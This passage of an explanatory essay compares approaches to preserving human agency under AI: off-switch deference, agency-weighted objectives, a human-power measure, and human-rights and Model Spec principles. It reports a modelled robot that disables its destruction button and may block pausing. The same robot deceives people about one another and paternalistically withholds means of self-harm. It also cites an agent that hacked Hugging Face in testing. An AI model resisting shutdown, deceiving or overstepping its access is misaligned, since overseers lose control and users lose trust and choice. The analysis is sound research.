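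If the controller turns the dial down without asking, the expected utility is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. That is better than doing nothing, so a controller with only those two options would act. But it could also ask her. She will agree if the change is worth 4 and refuse if it is worth −5, so the expected utility of asking is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

The same reasoning works for any action whose utility *U* the machine doesn't know. Someone who knows her own mind will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, which gives

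$$\mathrm{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathrm{E}[U],0)$$

The left-hand side is the value of letting Ana decide, and the right-hand side is the value of acting or not acting, whichever is better. The two are equal only if the machine is sure which is right for her. Russell and his colleagues apply this to a robot with an off switch in the off-switch game. If Ana would switch the robot off only when its plan was bad for her, a robot that is unsure about its plan does better by leaving the switch working.

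The benefit of asking shrinks as the controller learns. Asking is better than acting by 5(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that Ana cares more about sleep. The benefit also depends on how often she answers correctly. The last column below assumes that she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, perhaps because she is half asleep.

| Probability that she cares more about sleep | Turn it down | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs one time in ten |
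|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 3.10 | 3.60 | 3.19 |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 3.56 |

Even if Ana never errs, a small penalty for asking, such as 0.1 for waking her, stops the controller from asking once it is more than 98% sure. If she errs one time in ten, the controller does better by not asking once it is about 92% sure, even with no penalty for asking. The controller uses her decision only as a measurement of her utility, so it has no reason to let her decide once it has a better measurement.

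Its confidence may also be misplaced. Suppose the controller is 99% sure that Ana cares more about sleep, but she doesn't. It turns the dial down without asking, and she turns it back. The controller expects her to object 90% of the time if the change is bad for her and 10% of the time if it is good. Her objection therefore lowers the odds that she cares more about sleep from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1. The controller is still 92% sure, so it turns the dial down again. If she turns it back a second time, the odds fall to 11 to 9, the expected utility of turning it down again drops just below zero, and the controller leaves the dial alone.

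That calculation treats the two objections as independent evidence. If the controller attributes Ana's objections to her always underrating sleep, the second one adds no new evidence. And if its designer left out the possibility that she prefers warmth, the controller can't infer that preference from any number of objections. The argument for deference therefore depends on the choice model, which behaviour alone can't confirm.

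Heitzig and Potham (2026) add in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that assistance games require a person to have a true utility function that can be identified. Someone facing a hard choice of the kind Ruth Chang describes may not have one yet.

The argument is even weaker when the controller serves several people. When the flatmates are at home together, Ana's answer shows only what she prefers. A controller that maximises the sum of utilities has a reason to consult all three but not to let any one of them decide.

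### A separate term for agency

Mitelut and colleagues want protection that lasts even when a system is confident about what people want. Their proposal is to score agency separately and add it to the objective. They measure a person's agency at time *t* as the total value of the goals open to her:

$$F_t=\sum_i f(g_{i,t})$$

Here *g* is a goal and *f* is its value, which depends on how much the goal would add to her long-term well-being and whether she could achieve it. Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being.

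If a system looked only at this total, it could make up for the complete loss of one goal by improving another. To prevent this, they give a different weight to any goal that an action *a* makes less valuable:

$$K(a)=\sum_{\text{goals kept}} f(g_{i,t+1})\;+\sum_{\text{goals reduced}} c_i\,f(g_{i,t+1})$$

The first sum covers the goals that keep or gain value. The second covers the goals that lose value, each weighted by *c*.

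For each action, the system estimates how well the person would think it serves her intent, and adds *K*. It then chooses the action with the highest total. When an action affects several people, *K* covers all of their goals.

Suppose an assistant could rearrange Ana's week to improve her chances of promotion, leaving her little time for her painting class. The goal of promotion is currently worth 4 and painting 3, a total of 7. The new timetable would raise promotion to 9 and lower painting to 1. The plain total would rise to 10, so by that measure her agency would grow. With a *c* of ½ for painting, *K* would be 9.5, which still favours the new timetable.

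Mitelut and colleagues don't give a value for *c*. It has to be below 1 to discourage losses, but lowering it doesn't solve the problem, because *c* multiplies whatever value the goal has left. If the new timetable made painting impossible, that value would be zero, and *K* would be 9 for any *c*. A strongly negative *c* would make the problem worse. If *c* were −10 and the timetable left Ana a little time to paint, *K* would be −1, so the assistant would score higher by ending her painting altogether, which would give 9.

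It would be simple to subtract a multiple of the value lost instead:

$$K(a)=\sum_i\Big[f(g_{i,t+1})-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;f(g_{i,t})-f(g_{i,t+1})\big)\Big]$$

With λ = 1, cutting back on painting gives 10 − 2 = 8, which is better than 7, but ending it gives 9 − 3 = 6, which is worse.

The designer still has to choose λ. Mitelut and colleagues want their formula to allow for the possibility that no economic gain can make up for a loss of agency, which would require a very large λ. But almost everything a system does makes some goal harder for someone to reach. In the flat, any temperature is a setback for at least one resident, so a very large λ would rule out changing the setting. A moderate λ lets the system act, but then a big enough benefit can outweigh a loss of agency. A Kantian would object to that trade-off, just as they would to counting Ana's enjoyment of choosing as one more utility.

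The formula also depends on *f*, which requires a view about what is good for people. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems will increasingly have to make this judgement themselves, because people often fail to notice that they are losing control. But if Ana gave up painting because it bored her, the assistant could count this as a loss of agency and try to reverse it.

Calculating *K* would also take an enormous amount of computation, since the system would have to predict the long-term effects of each action on everyone's goals. As a practical substitute, Mitelut and colleagues suggest checking actions against basic rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

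### Human power as the whole objective

Heitzig and Potham's system aims only for people to be able to reach whatever goals they might have, and it doesn't estimate what anybody wants. The idea builds on "empowerment", which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a measure of how much information a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear connection to achieving goals, so they define a new measure.

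They treat a goal as a set of situations in which the person would have what she wanted. Her capability for goal *g* in situation *s* is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g\\ \gamma\,\mathrm{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *s*′ is the next situation and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach. If no next situation is possible and she hasn't reached the goal, her capability is 0. Apart from the discount for delay, capability is the probability that she would reach the goal if she had it. To estimate this, the robot needs a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal, including the mistakes they make.

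A person's power is then

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

measured in bits. If Ana can reliably set the dial to 18 or 21, and we ignore delay, she has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If the landlord locks the dial at 18, she has log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. If the dial is at 18 and Ana has only a 90% chance of getting it to 21, her power is then log₂(1 + 0.81) = 0.86 bits.

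They want ζ to be above 1 so that reliable options count for more. Suppose one machine lets you choose between tea and coffee. Another has two buttons, one giving you tea or juice at random and the other coffee or water. With ζ = 1, the two machines give you equal power, because four drinks with a 50% chance each count as much as two certain ones. With ζ = 2, the first machine gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power and the second gives log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0.

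To combine the power of different people, the robot uses

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where *h* runs over the people affected and ξ controls how strongly the measure favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give a score of −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If one has 2 bits and the other has none, the score is −log₂(¼ + 1) = −0.32, although the total number of bits is the same. Even giving the first person unlimited power would only bring the score back to 0.

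This protects a person's last bit of choice, but only against a limited number of others. Heitzig and Potham prove that if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to *k* other people who also start with 1 bit each can make up for one person falling from 1 bit to 0. When ξ is 1, this guarantee holds against only one other person. In the flat, the robot would take away Ana's only choice if Ben and Carl each ended up with more than 2 bits, which means more than four reliable options. Raising ξ to 2 would protect her against both of them, and protecting her against a million people would take a ξ of about 20.

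The full objective also covers future moments and different ways events could turn out. It penalises periods when people have little power, as well as uncertainty about how much they will have. The robot chooses actions by the same exponential rule as in a choice model, with long-term human power in place of utility, so it prefers better actions without always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham recommend this caution because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

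They work out what such a robot would do in several simple models. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. With ζ = 2, the ideal number of options is about *e*^*b* − 1, where *b* is the person's rationality parameter. That is 2 options when *b* is 1 and 19 when *b* is 3. A robot maximising Klyubin's measure would offer as many options as possible.

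The robot would also ask people to confirm commands. In one example, people give the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of a goal by 1%, so the robot would ask for one confirmation. A mistake would then go through only if the person made it twice. The robot would also make binding commitments about its behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. An earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), encourages commitments by having the robot assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for its effect on the robot, not for realism.

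Some of the model's predictions are less welcome. In most versions, the robot would let people pause it but would disable the button that destroys it, because permanently losing its help would reduce people's power. It might also block the pause button if people relied heavily on the robot or were likely to press the button often. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an uncertain robot leaves the switch working.

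The robot might also deceive people about each other if this helped them reach their goals. For example, it might tell Ben that Carl has already agreed to help pay for a new boiler, and tell Carl the same about Ben, so that both agree. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for giving people false beliefs about how others will behave. To reduce people's dependence on the robot, they suggest making it plan for a small chance that it will start acting at random or even try to minimise human power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

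These predictions come from proofs about toy models and from informal reasoning. Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

The main objection is that having options isn't the same as living well. The measure counts every goal equally, so Ana's ability to make herself ill adds as much to her power as her ability to recover. If the designer counts each half-degree from 18 to 21 as a separate goal, a fully working dial gives her log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits, while the choice of whether to have an operation gives her 1 bit. Capabilities avoid the problem of utility monsters because they can't exceed 1, but the designer still has to decide what counts as a separate goal.

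A defender can reply that a robot doesn't need to know which options matter, because people will choose the ones they care about. The robot would cook dinner when asked, because a person can bring about more with an obedient robot. But such a robot is less helpful to someone who can't ask, or who wants fewer options, like the smoker who gives his cigarettes to a friend.

The approach also doesn't rule out paternalism. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to withhold the means of self-harm unless it believes the person is very unlikely to harm herself with them, because an injury would reduce her later power. By the same reasoning, the robot might refuse to help a competent adult take up mountaineering. It would then be restricting her choices now to preserve her later ones, whether or not she agrees.

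Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals people actually have and gives those more weight. This would make the robot more useful but bring back the difficulties of inferring what people want. They also mention giving the robot another objective and forbidding it to let human power fall, though there may be situations where no action would satisfy that rule.

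### Rights and written principles

The last approach limits what a system may do, whatever its objective. Philosophers such as Nozick defend rights as limits of this kind, and the rights could come from a document that many countries already accept.

*Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a first test by researchers at Google. They turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into criteria for judging AI agents and compared these with AIR 2024, a list of AI risks drawn from 8 government policies and 16 sets of corporate guidelines. Two small language models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini, used both sets of criteria to assess 100 simulated failures by agents.

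In one case, a user asks an agent whether a new self-locking surgical suture can be patented. The agent misses an earlier description of the idea in a Japanese manual and wrongly says yes. The judges caught the mistake under both sets of criteria but gave different advice. Under AIR 2024, they told the agent to call its findings preliminary, add disclaimers and recommend a patent lawyer. Under the human rights criteria, they pointed out that a patent could make the suture too expensive for some patients, and told the agent to suggest consulting medical experts and to raise options such as humanitarian licensing, which helps keep a product affordable in poor countries.

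The researchers also told the judges to consider how vulnerable the affected people are and whether a harm can be undone. For example, compensation can usually make up for a financial loss but not for a death.

The experiment shows that human rights criteria can produce different feedback, which in this case focused more on people outside the conversation. It doesn't show that training on the feedback would make an agent behave better, because the researchers used the models only as judges. The example is also more about patients' access to medicine than the user's freedom to choose. An agent that pressed humanitarian licensing on an inventor who had asked only about a patent could become paternalistic.

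The researchers want to use rights as a source of rewards in training rather than as limits. If respecting a right earns a reward, the system may violate that right to get a larger reward. To make the right a limit, a developer would have to block actions that violate it, however large the reward.

Rights can also conflict. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues consider this an open problem because no single document settles every conflict and legal traditions differ on which right should take priority. They want agents to refer to court decisions and local frameworks instead of balancing the rights themselves.

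How current models handle such conflicts supports their caution. Samway, Takagi and colleagues, in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave eleven models 1,152 artificial scenarios in eight languages, with trade-offs involving 24 articles of the Universal Declaration. They found systematic biases in which rights the models would limit. *UDHRBench* (2026) reports that common measures of safety and fairness don't track whether models comply with human rights, and that the most serious violations pass ordinary safety filters. A developer who wants a model to respect rights therefore has to test for that directly.

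AI companies also write their own principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. The 2025 version includes a few red lines, one of which is that humanity should control how AI is used. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The red lines stayed the same, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains that respecting agency here means helping people make their own decisions and pursue their own goals.

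The new text addresses the worry about a controller that knows best. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may consider what a user would think after learning more or reflecting. For instance, it can suggest to a user who is about to send an angry email that she might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Doctors have to respect the same distinction with a patient who can still speak. Under this rule, the controller could tell Ana that the heat is spoiling her sleep, but it would have to let her set the dial.

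OpenAI applies a similar idea to personal information. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that when a user is comparing job offers, the model can consider her earlier wish for predictable hours if it says so and lets her correct it. In another example, a user asks for chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy, rather than ignore it or add the note without asking.

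The case is harder when a user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a cake, the model reminds her of that instruction but places the order if she says she wants to override it. This gives her latest decision priority over her earlier one. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, so that overriding such an instruction would at least take considerable effort. Both approaches are meant to respect her agency, but they differ over whether it includes the power to limit her later choices.

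Mowshowitz also complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance for difficult cases. OpenAI decides what the document says, and users can direct the model only within the limits it sets. Writing a principle down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, and CNA notes that one of OpenAI's autonomous agents had earlier hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing.

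In November 2026, Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued publicly against handing control of society to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* describes an Axios report that such statements were a reaction to a belief, reportedly widespread among Anthropic's staff, that people should leave some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will and said that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.
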